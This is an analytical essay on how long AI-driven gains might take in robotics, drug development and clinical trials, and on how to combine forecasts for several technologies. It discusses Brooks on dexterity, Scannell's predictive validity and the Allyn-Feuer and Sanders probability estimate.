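Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that companies are collecting the wrong kind of data. Brooks, whose companies have built robots since the Roomba vacuum cleaner, criticises Tesla and Figure for planning to train humanoid robots from video alone. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and video doesn't record what they sense. He cites an experiment in which a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. When her fingertips were numbed, she fumbled and dropped matches, and the task took four times as long.

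He also argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers already had good ways to record and process them. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back. He concludes that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

Readers objected that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that she is a law clerk and would not be dexterous enough for factory work or nursing. Another reader suggested that robots could use other sensors, such as infrared or ultrasound. Brooks agreed, because his argument was against robots learning from ordinary cameras alone.

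Later results count against part of his argument. Brooks had cited 15 household tasks proposed by his colleague Benjie Holson in September 2025 as evidence of how far robots had to go. Holson expected them to take years. Within months Physical Intelligence had demonstrated 11 of them, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, or 10 by Understanding AI's count. Its robot cleaned peanut butter off its fingers, a task Brooks had singled out. It also turned a key in a lock, which Holson had thought extremely hard without force sensing.

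These robots still failed about half the time, so a sense of touch may matter more for reliability than for doing a task at all. Simple hands also limited the robots. The robot could peel an orange only with a tool, and it couldn't turn a shirt sleeve the right way out because its gripper didn't fit inside, which better software would not have fixed.

### Falls, batteries and cost

Brooks also objects to robots on legs for safety reasons. Today's humanoids keep their balance with powerful motors and stiff legs, so a fall can injure anyone nearby. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, weighs eight times as much and hits correspondingly harder. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot. This is a serious obstacle for robots that care for the elderly, but a much smaller one for robots in fenced-off factories. Brooks expects most "humanoids" to have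 wheels instead of legs within 15 years.

Battery life is another reason to prefer wheels. Rivière and Denain report that the best four-legged robots run for about two hours, and wheeled ones for 10 to 20 hours.

A robot's hourly cost depends on its price and how long it lasts. Suppose it works 20 hours a day for three years, or 21,900 hours, at a quarter of human speed. At $20,000, the price of 1X's Neo, it would cost about $3.70 for each hour of human work it replaced, before electricity, repairs and human help. At $130,000, the price that Rivière and Denain give for Figure's robot, it would cost about $24. If the robots wore out after one year, both figures would triple. They could easily wear out that soon, because according to Brooks nobody has yet made jointed fingers that last in industrial use.

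Robot prices may not fall as quickly as computer prices. Wladawsky-Berger quotes Brooks as saying that the price of machines that lift real loads might at best fall by three quarters. That would bring the cost of the more expensive robot down to about $6 an hour, well below wages in rich countries but above those in many poor ones.

### How long it would take to build enough robots

Factories around the world install roughly half a million industrial robots a year and have nearly five million in use. Most repeat fixed movements, so their number is a poor guide to how many general-purpose robots there will be. Manufacturers probably delivered between 10,000 and 20,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

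Suppose that 1.5 billion people do mainly manual work. A tenth of that is 150 million workers. A robot that works at a quarter of human speed, but for 140 hours a week instead of 40, does almost as much as one person, so the world would need about 150 million robots. If companies build 20,000 capable ones in the first year and none wears out, the time required depends on how fast production grows:

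| Yearly growth in production | Years to reach 150 million robots |
|---|---|
| 30% | 29 |
| 50% | 20 |
| 100% | 13 |
| 200% | 9 |

Epoch AI estimates that a surge in demand could double robot production every 10 to 16 months. At that pace, the world would have enough robots in 11 to 16 years, if companies could keep it up for so long. Slower robots would delay this less than slower growth in production would. If each robot worked at a tenth of human speed instead of a quarter, the world would need 2.5 times as many, but with production doubling every year, building them would take only about 16 months longer.

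A shortage of parts could slow production well before the doubling ends. In the thirteenth year of doubling, factories would have to build about 80 million robots, close to the number of vehicles they build each year today. If each robot had 30 powered joints, that year's robots would need 2.4 billion actuators, the motor-and-gear units that move the joints. Compact motors usually contain rare-earth magnets, most of which come from China. At 3 kilograms of magnets per robot, the total would be about 240,000 tonnes, probably close to the world's current annual output. Designers could use weaker magnets, but the motors would be heavier and would drain the battery faster.

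Rapid growth in production also starts only when robots are good enough for millions of customers to want them. If that takes until 2032, the number of robots would reach a tenth of the manual workforce around 2045, even if production doubled every year from then on.

### Whether some physical work will always need people

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, argues formally that the benefits of transformative AI might depend on progress in robotics. Restrepo showed that if machines can do every task with a finite amount of compute, growth in compute eventually automates all essential work. Bara assumes instead that some essential physical tasks would take infinite compute, or that the supply of compute stops growing before there is enough to automate them. Under either assumption, people keep doing those tasks and earning a fixed share of income.

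The conclusion follows from the assumption, but it is doubtful that machines would need infinite compute to do physical work. Humans do it with finite energy and computation, so a machine should in principle be able to as well. A lasting limit on compute is more plausible, though nobody knows where it would be.

Even under Bara's assumptions, people who remain essential do not necessarily hold back growth. His main result assumes that σ is 1, so adding cognitive work keeps raising output even though the amount of physical labour is fixed. If σ is below 1, as the evidence on weak links suggests, output would reach a ceiling and nearly all income would go to the people doing the scarce physical work.

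Bara also works through an example in which cognitive and physical work both take a finite amount of computing. Machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. The example assumes that an hour of physical work takes 10²¹ operations and that people do a billion hours of it a year, so machines need 10³⁰ operations a year to do it all. The supply of computing starts at 10²² operations a year and grows by 22% a year.

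The starting figure seems to be a mistake, because elsewhere in the paper 10²² is the world's AI computing capacity in operations per second, and a year has about 32 million seconds. With that correction, the wait for physical work falls from 92 years to about six. But a billion hours is a year's work for only half a million people. For 1.5 billion manual workers, the wait would be about 46 years at Bara's growth rate, or ten if compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of AI chip sales. None of these figures includes the time needed to build the robots, so the example gives little reason to think compute will be the main obstacle.

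### People directed by AI

AI could also increase physical output by telling people what to do, the first stage of the industrial explosion that Davidson and Hadshar describe. With a headset, a novice could learn which wire to connect, but instruction helps less with manual skill. Physical Intelligence compares explaining a task to a robot with explaining violin playing to a pupil, who still has to practise. But people start with an advantage over robots, since they already know how to hold a tool.

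Suppose electricians spend 40% of their time diagnosing faults, looking things up and correcting mistakes, and AI saves them all of that time. They would complete 1.67 times as many jobs. To complete ten times as many, they would have to save 90% of their time, which AI advice can't achieve if they spend more than half their time pulling cable.

Office workers who lose their jobs to AI could move into manual work. If they doubled the manual workforce and became as productive as the people already in it, the two effects together would multiply physical work by about 3.3. That would be a large gain for housing and energy, but retraining would take years, and the increase would still be well short of tenfold.

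Machines would have to supply the rest, but not all of them would have to be general-purpose robots. Mining companies already use thousands of self-driving lorries. Bara suggests investing in better tools and exoskeletons, which would raise the output of the people who remain.

### Which benefits need robots

Factory goods could become much cheaper before robots become dexterous. Rivière and Denain describe a view that manufacturers have already divided most of their work between specialised machines and human judgement, so more dexterous robots would add little. They also describe the opposing view, that flexible robots would let small firms automate work that doesn't justify a custom production line. Both could be true, in which case AI-designed machinery would lower the price of mass-produced goods first, and dexterous robots would matter more for repairs and small batches.

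Housing depends more on progress in robotics because building sites change every day, and robots work poorly in changing surroundings. Builders could avoid part of this problem by making whole rooms in factories, where conditions are controlled. But without capable robots, people would still have to prepare the ground and connect the pipes and wires.

Home care may take the longest to benefit from AI. A robot that helps someone out of bed has to be gentle, reliable and safe to touch, and greater speed or longer working hours would not make up for dropping a patient. Medical research can continue without such robots, though they would speed it up.

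## Biotechnology and the time that experiments take

Very capable AI could propose far more treatments than anyone could test. Most drugs that look promising in cells and animals fail in people, often after years of trials. So even if AI did all of a biologist's thinking, medical progress would still depend on how long trials take and how well researchers can predict which drugs will pass them.

### From a target to an approved drug

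Drug developers choose a target, usually a protein that seems to drive the disease, and look for a molecule that acts on it and passes tests in cells and animals. If regulators allow human trials, the developers check the drug's safety in a small group (phase I), look for signs that it works in patients (phase II), and compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group (phase III). They then apply for approval and must show that they can manufacture the drug to a consistent standard.

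Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the share of drugs that passed each stage between 2014 and 2023:

| Stage | Share that pass | Left from every 100 that enter phase I |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47% | 47 |
| Phase II | 28% | 13 |
| Phase III | 55% | 7.2 |
| Approval | 92% | 6.7 |

The usual estimate of the success rate for the whole drug development process is 10%. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) criticises the analyses behind this estimate for covering short periods and using biased methods.

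Human trials take up most of the time needed to develop a drug. In 2025 the median drug needed ten years of clinical development, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026). Choosing a molecule to develop takes another 2.5 to 4 years on average, according to Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* puts the average cost of taking a drug from discovery to launch at $2.67 billion in 2025, a fifth more than in 2024.

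### Faster design or fewer failures

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, including four years of design and animal testing. If AI cut those four years to nothing, development would take six years, making it about 1.7 times as fast. The speedup is smaller with present durations. If four years of early work come before ten years of trials, eliminating the early work makes development only 1.4 times as fast.

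Now suppose that AI doesn't speed anything up, but raises the share of drugs that succeed from 10% to 20%. The same number of trial programmes would then produce twice as many approved drugs on average.

Which of these two improvements is better depends on how far ahead one looks. A company might start developing ten drugs every year, with one in ten succeeding after ten years. After 20 years it would have ten approved drugs. Instant design would raise that to 14, because approvals would start four years earlier but arrive at the same rate. Doubling the success rate would raise it to 20. Instant design gives more approved drugs until year 14, and falls further behind every year after that.

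Failed candidates also take up places in trials. If AI can supply almost unlimited candidates, these places become the scarce input, much like experiments in the earlier research model. Doubling the success rate then raises approvals as much as doubling the number of trials, without the need to recruit more patients.

### Why small gains in prediction matter so much

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years. Jack Scannell, who studies the productivity of drug research, named this Eroom's law, after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. Yet research tools improved enormously over the same period. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster, and in the 1980s and 1990s the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold.

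Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, think the explanation is predictive validity, or how closely a test's results match what later happens in people. They measure it as a correlation, where 1 means the test ranks candidate drugs perfectly and 0 means the ranking is worthless.

The table applies their model to a case in which 1% of all candidates would work in people. It shows how many of the chosen drugs work, depending on how accurate the test is and how many candidates the company screens for each one it chooses.

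| Correlation with results in people | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 | Best of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% | 46% |

Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 helps slightly more than screening ten times as many candidates. When the correlation is only 0.1, screening even a hundred times as many candidates achieves almost nothing. Accurate tests and fast screening are therefore complements, and AI that designs molecules quickly is worth much more to a company with a good test. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell tells Lubroth that AI trained on poor biological models only increases the number of "wrong answers you can generate per second".

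Scannell and Bosley suspect that researchers have used up the best tests. If an animal model predicts human results well, companies soon find good drugs with it and the disease stops being a priority. Research then moves to diseases such as Alzheimer's, which have poor models. Companies also have little reason to pay for better models. Once a company publishes early trial results, competitors can see its target and make their own drugs against it without having paid for the model.

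This is a hypothesis, and Scannell has proposed other causes for Eroom's law, including stricter regulation and the difficulty of improving on cheap older drugs. Researchers also rarely know how well a test's results correlate with results in humans, so the advice to improve that correlation is hard to follow. Still, the decline in drugs per dollar stopped around 2010. Scannell and Bosley attribute a rise in approvals after 2012 to better models for rare diseases and some cancers with simple genetic causes. The drug companies Vertex and Regeneron have chosen diseases with exceptionally strong human genetic evidence, according to Drug Target Review.

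AI could help build better tests, for example by combining data from human tissue, genetics and medical records. Researchers would not need another ten years to check such a test, because thousands of drugs have already succeeded or failed in people. If companies released the results, researchers could see at once whether the test would have separated the drugs that worked from those that failed. But this works poorly for diseases that no drug has treated well, since there are no successes to check the test against.

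### AI-designed drugs in trials

Insilico Medicine developed rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The drug is among the best-studied for which AI found both the target and the molecule. The company says its AI tools have cut the average time to choose a molecule to 13 months. If trials still take ten years, that reduction makes the whole process 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast.

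*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a phase IIa trial of the drug. According to BiopharmaTrend's *AI-designed TNIK inhibitor shows lung function gains in IPF*, 71 patients at 22 sites in China received either a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took the highest daily dose all at once and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on the placebo.

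That is an encouraging result from a very small trial, with fewer than 20 patients per group on average. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* notes that the data on quality of life were largely inconclusive and that Xu and colleagues want longer and larger trials. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether patients live longer. Insilico has planned a phase III trial, but even if rentosertib works, two existing drugs would be hard to displace because they are about to lose their patents and become cheaper, according to Drug Discovery News' *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment*.

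Most evidence on AI-designed drugs as a group comes from a count by Jayatunga and colleagues. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of the 24 drugs with results passed phase I, and 4 of 10 passed phase II. Because only ten drugs had phase II results, the true success rate in that phase could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation for these figures. Phase I trials mostly test the molecule itself, and AI seems good at designing molecules that the body tolerates. Phase II trials test whether acting on the target helps patients, which AI has not yet made much easier to predict. But *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites the objection that most of these drugs rely on well-understood biology and chemistry, so they were less likely to cause safety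 problems anyway. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that many of the results come from the companies themselves, which use the label "AI-discovered" loosely.

Newer data show the same pattern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compared AI-assisted drugs at small companies with other drugs at similar companies. In the latest three years, 75% of the AI-assisted drugs passed phase I, a far higher share than of the other drugs, but the two groups did about equally well in phase II. Too few drugs had completed phase III to compare the groups there. The sample was again small, though IQVIA had verified that the companies used AI.

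If the industry's success rate in phase I rose from 47% to 75% and nothing else changed, 10.6% of drugs would reach the market instead of 6.7%. That would be a large gain even without better predictions about targets. However, Norstella reports that more than 75% of all drugs passed phase I in 2006 to 2008, before modern AI. The rate later fell partly because companies used early measurements to abandon weak drugs sooner, so a high pass rate in phase I is not always a good sign.

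There have also been clear failures. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion found limited benefit from one of its drugs, that Exscientia stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's disappointing data, and that BenevolentAI dismissed 30% of its staff after its leading drug failed.

Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind that builds on AlphaFold, has taken longer than it expected to reach clinical trials. Its founder, Demis Hassabis, first promised trials by the end of 2025 and then by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*. In November 2026, five years after its launch, the company announced $5 billion of new funding and said its first drugs were still heading towards clinical trials (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* reports that the company's software more than doubles AlphaFold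 3's accuracy on the hardest problems in predicting how molecules bind to proteins, but this is the company's own measurement.

Across the industry, AI has not yet made drug development cheaper or faster. Deloitte's *Weight loss drugs boom drives pharma R&D returns* suggests that AI is probably adding to the cost of each drug. But these results are weak evidence of what today's AI can do, because companies used the AI of several years ago to design the drugs now finishing trials. Because of the same delay, a real improvement in 2026 would hardly affect approvals before the 2030s.

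### Automated laboratories and a disputed enzyme

Laboratory robots could shorten the time between experiments. Suppose each round of work on cells takes two days of handling and analysis and five days of growth. If robots and AI made the handling and analysis instantaneous, a round would take five days instead of seven, making the work 1.4 times as fast. The larger gain would come from running thousands of experiments at once, at least where none depends on another's result.

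Automation makes poor tests faster but not more accurate. A robot that tests a million molecules on the wrong kind of cell will find many drugs that fail in people. Robots would be more useful if they grew and compared different kinds of human tissue, so that researchers could learn which respond to drugs as patients do.

The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that Anthropic has opened a biology laboratory near San Francisco, where it is studying whether AI can control laboratory robots with little human help. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company's scientists had asked Claude to look for interesting examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is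 sparking controversy* reports that 950 AI agents searched for 21 hours and narrowed the candidates to 20. One agent then found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme, somewhat like the pattern in the bacterial system behind CRISPR.

According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic acknowledges that biologists already knew of the enzyme, but claims credit for noticing the pattern and recognising that the parts might form a system.

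Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says that his group had studied the same system for four years and had already found this pattern. He had also shared unpublished findings with Claude while using it at work, and he worries that Anthropic trained later models on them. Anthropic says, in a statement quoted in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists have no access to them.

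No established evidence supports Mestre's suspicion, but outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's denial either. If Claude worked independently, it found in 21 hours something that had taken experts much longer, although Mestre's group was doing more than searching for one pattern. If Claude drew on his findings, the result makes it look more capable than it is alone.

On either account, the slow part is still to come. Anthropic has not determined what the system does or shown that it can edit genes. AI could greatly shorten a delay like the one before CRISPR became a gene-editing tool, but only if it can also suggest and direct the right laboratory experiments.

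### Delays from biology and delays from rules

The median drug now takes ten years to get from the start of trials to patients. At that pace, a drug that entered trials on the day powerful AI arrived would only just reach patients by the end of the decade Amodei's forecast covers. His forecast therefore depends on much faster trials as well as better drugs.

Some of the delay has little to do with biology. IQVIA blames slow recruitment, long trials and gaps between trials. Those gaps grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). The institute's earlier *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics* names recruitment as the largest opportunity to save time. AI could search medical records for suitable patients, write the applications and plan the next trial before the last one ends. Suppose that treating and observing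 patients takes four of the ten years, and recruitment, gaps and paperwork take the other six. Cutting those six years to one would halve the total.

The Covid-19 pandemic showed how fast clinical trials can go. In March 2020 British researchers began testing treatments in ordinary hospitals, with simple rules for enrolling patients. By June they had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. They had an unusual advantage, because hospitals were full of patients with the same disease and outcomes were clear within weeks.

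Regulators have begun to remove some delays. A 2022 American law ended the requirement to test every drug on animals before human trials, and in 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) started offering selected drugs a review of one or two months instead of the usual ten or more. Roland also reports that the FDA has drafted guidance on using AI in applications, and that Japan's regulator has appointed a chief AI officer. These reforms are useful, but they save little time compared with how long the trials take. Cutting a review from ten months to two shortens a 14-year process by about 5%.

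More effective drugs would shorten trials too. As a rule of thumb, if a drug's effect is twice as large, researchers need only a quarter as many patients to detect it. This supports Amodei's claim that trials of very effective drugs could finish in about a year. Safety is harder to establish quickly. If a side effect harms one patient in a thousand, researchers must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

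Prevention trials need many people or a long time. Suppose that 2% of healthy volunteers would develop a disease each year and a drug prevents a quarter of those cases. To detect the benefit reliably, researchers need about 380 cases in total, which takes just over two years with 10,000 volunteers and about five months with 50,000. Recruiting more people can therefore shorten the trial, but only if the drug starts to work at once. If a drug protects the brain only after ten years of use, a larger trial will not reveal the benefit any sooner.

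### Surrogate endpoints and simulated patients

Researchers often avoid a long wait by using a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. The rentosertib trial, for example, measured lung capacity. For HIV, the amount of virus in the blood predicts the course of the disease so well that companies can show within months that a treatment works.

Surrogates can also mislead. After a heart attack, patients with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors gave many of them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. When researchers later compared two of these drugs with a placebo, the drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but more than twice as many patients died on them as on the placebo.

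A surrogate for ageing would be especially valuable. Scientists can estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on their DNA, but nobody has shown that treatments that lower this estimate also lengthen life. Researchers would have to follow treated people for many years to show this, but they would need to do so thoroughly only once for each kind of treatment. Similar drugs could then go through much shorter trials.

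Simulated patients could save time in two ways. The more modest way is for an AI model to predict how each patient in a trial would do without the drug, so that researchers can compare the prediction with what happens. This reduces random noise, so the trial needs fewer patients. If the predictions have a correlation of r with the real outcomes, the number of patients needed falls by a fraction of roughly r², or about 25% at a correlation of 0.5. The trial still has a placebo group to reveal any error in the predictions.

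In the ambitious version, a computer simulates what the drug itself does and replaces the trial. Such a simulation is another predictive test in Scannell and Bosley's sense, and it can include only the biology that scientists understand. A simulation based on the accepted cardiology of the 1980s would have supported using the fatal heart drugs. Better AI could find such mistakes sooner by examining far more human data, but regulators would be reckless to trust a simulation before it had correctly predicted the results of many real trials.

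### Which medical benefits could come quickly

AI could improve treatment sooner where no new molecule is needed. It can already help doctors diagnose diseases and choose among existing treatments. Scannell and Bosley put the number of approved drug molecules at only about a thousand, so AI could examine every one for new uses. Researchers already know a good deal about the safety of these drugs, so they could often start with a phase II trial.

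New drugs could also come fairly soon for infections and for inherited diseases with a single known cause. The targets are clear, and doctors can often see within weeks or months whether a treatment works. If regulators and hospitals sped up recruitment as well, development could take a few years instead of more than ten. Cancer is a mixed case because a tumour may shrink within months, but researchers need longer to learn whether patients survive.

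Treatments for Alzheimer's disease and most psychiatric illnesses will probably take longer, because researchers still lack tests that predict well what will help patients. AI could produce excellent molecules for the wrong targets for years. A breakthrough in understanding these diseases, which might come from AI, would shorten the wait considerably, but trials of the first few drugs would still have to confirm it in people.

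Proving that a drug slows ageing would take the longest. A trial that gave 50-year-olds a drug to keep them healthy at 80 would take 30 years if researchers waited to see their health at that age. Researchers could instead start with older volunteers and check whether the drug reduced deaths within five or ten years, but a drug that works best in middle age might then seem useless. Many people would probably not wait for proof. If a drug looked safe and improved every available surrogate measure, they might take it for decades before anyone knew whether it lengthened life.

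## Estimating when all the parts will be ready

A benefit that needs several technologies can't fully arrive until all of them are good enough and plentiful enough. The date when that happens is the benefit's joint arrival. Because it is the latest of several uncertain dates, it is usually later than a forecast for any one of the technologies suggests. For example, proof that a drug slows ageing may come decades after AI designs the drug.

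### Why joint arrival is later than it looks

If each of the five technologies had a 50% chance of being ready by 2035, and their dates were independent, the chance that all five would be ready by then would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. For a 50% chance of having all five by then, each would need a chance of about 87%.

The length of this delay depends on how uncertain the individual dates are. If the forecast for each technology is a bell curve centred on 2035 with a standard deviation of nine years, each has an 87% chance of being ready by about 2045, so joint arrival is most likely to be a decade later than the individual forecasts suggest. With a standard deviation of three years, the delay shrinks to a little over three years.

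The dates are unlikely to be independent, because an investment boom could bring several technologies forward and a war over Taiwan could delay several. If every pair of dates had a correlation of 0.5, there would be a one in six chance of having all five technologies by 2035 and an even chance of having them all by around 2042.

AI is the most important link between the dates. Suppose that AI has a 50% chance of being ready by 2035 and, if it is, each of the other four technologies independently has an 80% chance. The chance that all five are ready is then 0.5 × 0.8⁴, or about 20%. That is much higher than the 3% we would get from five independent 50% chances, but even if AI is ready, the chance that the other four are all ready is only 41%.

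These calculations may be too strict in treating every technology as indispensable. A very capable AI might manage with clumsy robots, and efficient algorithms might need fewer chips. If success only required the total of five equally uncertain contributions to be above average, its chance would be 50% instead of 3%. The 3% assumes a σ of zero, which means no technology can replace another. Evidence that σ is low in the short run supports the pessimistic calculations for the next few years, but less clearly for the next twenty.

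### Ten factors and a 0.4% chance

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry to an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. It uses the contest's definition of transformative AGI, which is roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the probability of each of ten conditions, assuming the earlier ones had been met.

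| Condition, by 2043 | Estimate in 2023 | How it looks after 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | More likely |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% | More likely for work at a computer, unclear for physical work |
| AI costs less than $25 an hour to run per human equivalent | 16% | Much more likely |
| Companies invent and mass-produce cheap, good robots | 60% | Still very uncertain |
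| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | Somewhat more likely for chips, less clear for power |
| Regulation does not cause too much delay | 70% | Perhaps less likely |
| AI itself does not cause too much delay | 90% | Uncertain |
| Wars do not cause too much delay | 70% | Little changed |
| Pandemics do not cause too much delay | 90% | Little changed |
| Depressions do not cause too much delay | 95% | Little changed |

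The chance that the first three conditions are all met is 3.8%. Including the requirements for robots, chips and power lowers it to 1.1%, and accounting for the five kinds of delay lowers it to 0.4%.

The estimate for running costs lowers the final answer the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought computing would have to become at least 100,000 times more cost-efficient, partly because they believed the brain does an enormous amount of computation. Erdil and Besiroglu, writing in the same year, put the chips and electricity for an AI worker at about $15,000, which is less than $2 an hour when spread over just one year of continuous work. If Erdil and Besiroglu were right, the running-cost condition was close to certain to be met, and replacing its 16% probability with 100% would raise the final answer from 0.4% to 2.5%.

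Sanders has defended the estimate for robots by arguing that today's robot bodies couldn't do most human jobs even with human-level AI controlling them. Human bodies, by contrast, repair themselves, last for decades and have sensors everywhere. He points out that many people would steer robots remotely for a dollar an hour, yet companies rarely hire them. This is a useful test because it separates the quality of the body from that of the software. But remote control deprives the operator of touch, so some of the failures may come from the connection and not the robot.

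### The multiple stage fallacy

Many readers thought that the method guaranteed a low answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, calls this kind of mistake the "multiple stage fallacy". jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes his explanation, which has three parts:

- People multiply the chances of the stages as they look today, when they should assume at each stage that all the earlier ones succeeded. Even people who know this tend to adjust too little.
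- They overlook other routes to the same outcome, so some of the stages may be unnecessary.
- They tend to give each stage a middling probability, so anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by listing enough stages.

Yudkowsky's example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. At even odds for each stage, Trump's chance was about 2%, but he won the nomination. Someone who had watched him survive the first four stages would have had good reason to doubt that his odds in the fifth were still even.

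Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about the fallacy and tried to avoid it. They say their estimate for chips and power would have been far below 46% if they hadn't assumed success with algorithms, costs and robots. Their figures for wars and pandemics are the chances of avoiding delays that push the technology past 2043, not the chances of avoiding such events altogether.

They add that the low final probability comes from uncertainty, since none of the ten estimates is extreme. But this is very close to Yudkowsky's complaint, because ten moderate guesses have produced an extremely confident conclusion, and small errors in the same direction would change it greatly. If every chance of failure that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated was twice the true one, the correct answer would be 12%, about 30 times theirs.

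jefftk defends the method in general. Businesses routinely predict sales by estimating what share of customers will get through each step of a purchase, and this works reasonably well. Listing the steps also counters the tendency to underestimate how long plans take. He thinks two examples of failure are too few to condemn the approach. That seems fair, but a business can check its estimates against thousands of past customers, whereas nobody has watched even one economy automate nearly all work.

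The objection about other routes is harder to answer. Critics of the 0.4% estimate noted that how good the robots must be depends on how good the AI is, and that how many chips are needed depends on the algorithms. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for this partly by considering a wide range of computing needs. Still, a table with a separate row for each technology makes it easy to count the same difficulty twice.

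Their estimate also depends heavily on the deadline, rising from 0.4% for 2043 to 41% for 2100. They expect many of the same obstacles to be overcome eventually, so the 0.4% mostly reflects how long they think that will take.

### How the ten factors look after 2026

Running costs have moved furthest from the 2023 estimate. According to figures from Genewein and colleagues, the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. If that continued, a 100,000-fold reduction that began in 2023 would take a little over eight years, ending in about 2031. The hardest tasks may need larger models and longer reasoning, which would offset some of the saving, but the 2023 estimate of 16% now looks much too low.

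The estimate for robots has held up better. Even if companies build 20,000 capable robots in 2030 and double production every year, by 2043 they will have enough for only a tenth of the world's manual work, and the contest's definition requires nearly all of it. A 60% chance was therefore generous, unless robots soon start to build robots or specialised machines do much of the manual work.

The pause in Texas showed that regulation has become more likely, but a delay of months hardly matters for a deadline 17 years away. A lasting international agreement to slow AI would matter far more.

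If recent progress had made the first three conditions certain, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's other seven estimates would still give a joint chance of only 10%. All of the remaining doubt would come from robots, chips, power and possible disruptions. But AI that met those three conditions would presumably also help with robots and chips. If it halved the chance of failure for each of these two conditions, the joint chance would rise to 22%.

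Sanders doubts that early AI would help so much. If AI did half the work at OpenAI, he argues, its 400 employees in 2023 could do the work of 800, which would be useful but not revolutionary. AI that cost as much as a person would also add little, because companies could already hire additional clever people and choose not to. And an AI that needs a vast number of chips to train can't help build the factories that make those chips.

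His last point is right about any single system, but earlier systems can help with the chips for the next one. The point about hiring depends on talent being plentiful, and the salaries of leading AI researchers suggest it isn't. The disagreement is mainly about how much AI will speed up work on the other technologies, and a timetable is more useful for that question than a list of probabilities.

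### How AI changes the other dates

Suppose robotics needs another 20 years of work at today's pace. AI arrives after five years and triples the pace. The remaining 15 years of work then take five, so robotics is ready in year 10 instead of year 20.

Now suppose that five of those 15 years are unavoidable waiting, such as testing how long the joints last. AI cuts the other ten years to 3.3, and robotics is ready after about 13 years. If more powerful AI made the work ten times as fast, robotics would be ready in year 11 instead. Even infinitely fast work would not make it ready before year 10.

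This also shows why forecasters shouldn't treat the technologies as independent. In the example without waiting, each year's delay in AI delays robotics by eight months. If AI never arrived, robotics would take the full 20 years. A forecaster who is wrong about when AI will arrive will therefore probably be wrong in the same direction about several other dates.

Cheap intelligence can also arrive gradually. If AI speeds up robotics by only a fifth today, it is already shortening the 20 years, so the date when AI counts as "powerful" matters less than how much it helps before then.

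### Critical paths and lead times

Project managers estimate a finishing date by listing the tasks, how long each takes and which tasks have to wait for others. The longest chain of dependent tasks is called the critical path, and the project can't finish any sooner than that chain. Consider a hypothetical factory that will make general-purpose robots:

- A grid connection takes five years.
- Designing a good enough robot hand takes three years.
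- Collecting data with the finished hand and training the software takes another three.
- Building the production line takes two years, once the hand's design is final.
- Testing everything together takes one year, after all the other work.

The factory needs seven years, although these tasks add up to 14 and the longest takes five. The critical path runs from the hand to the data and then to testing (3 + 3 + 1 years). The grid connection could be a year late without delaying the factory.

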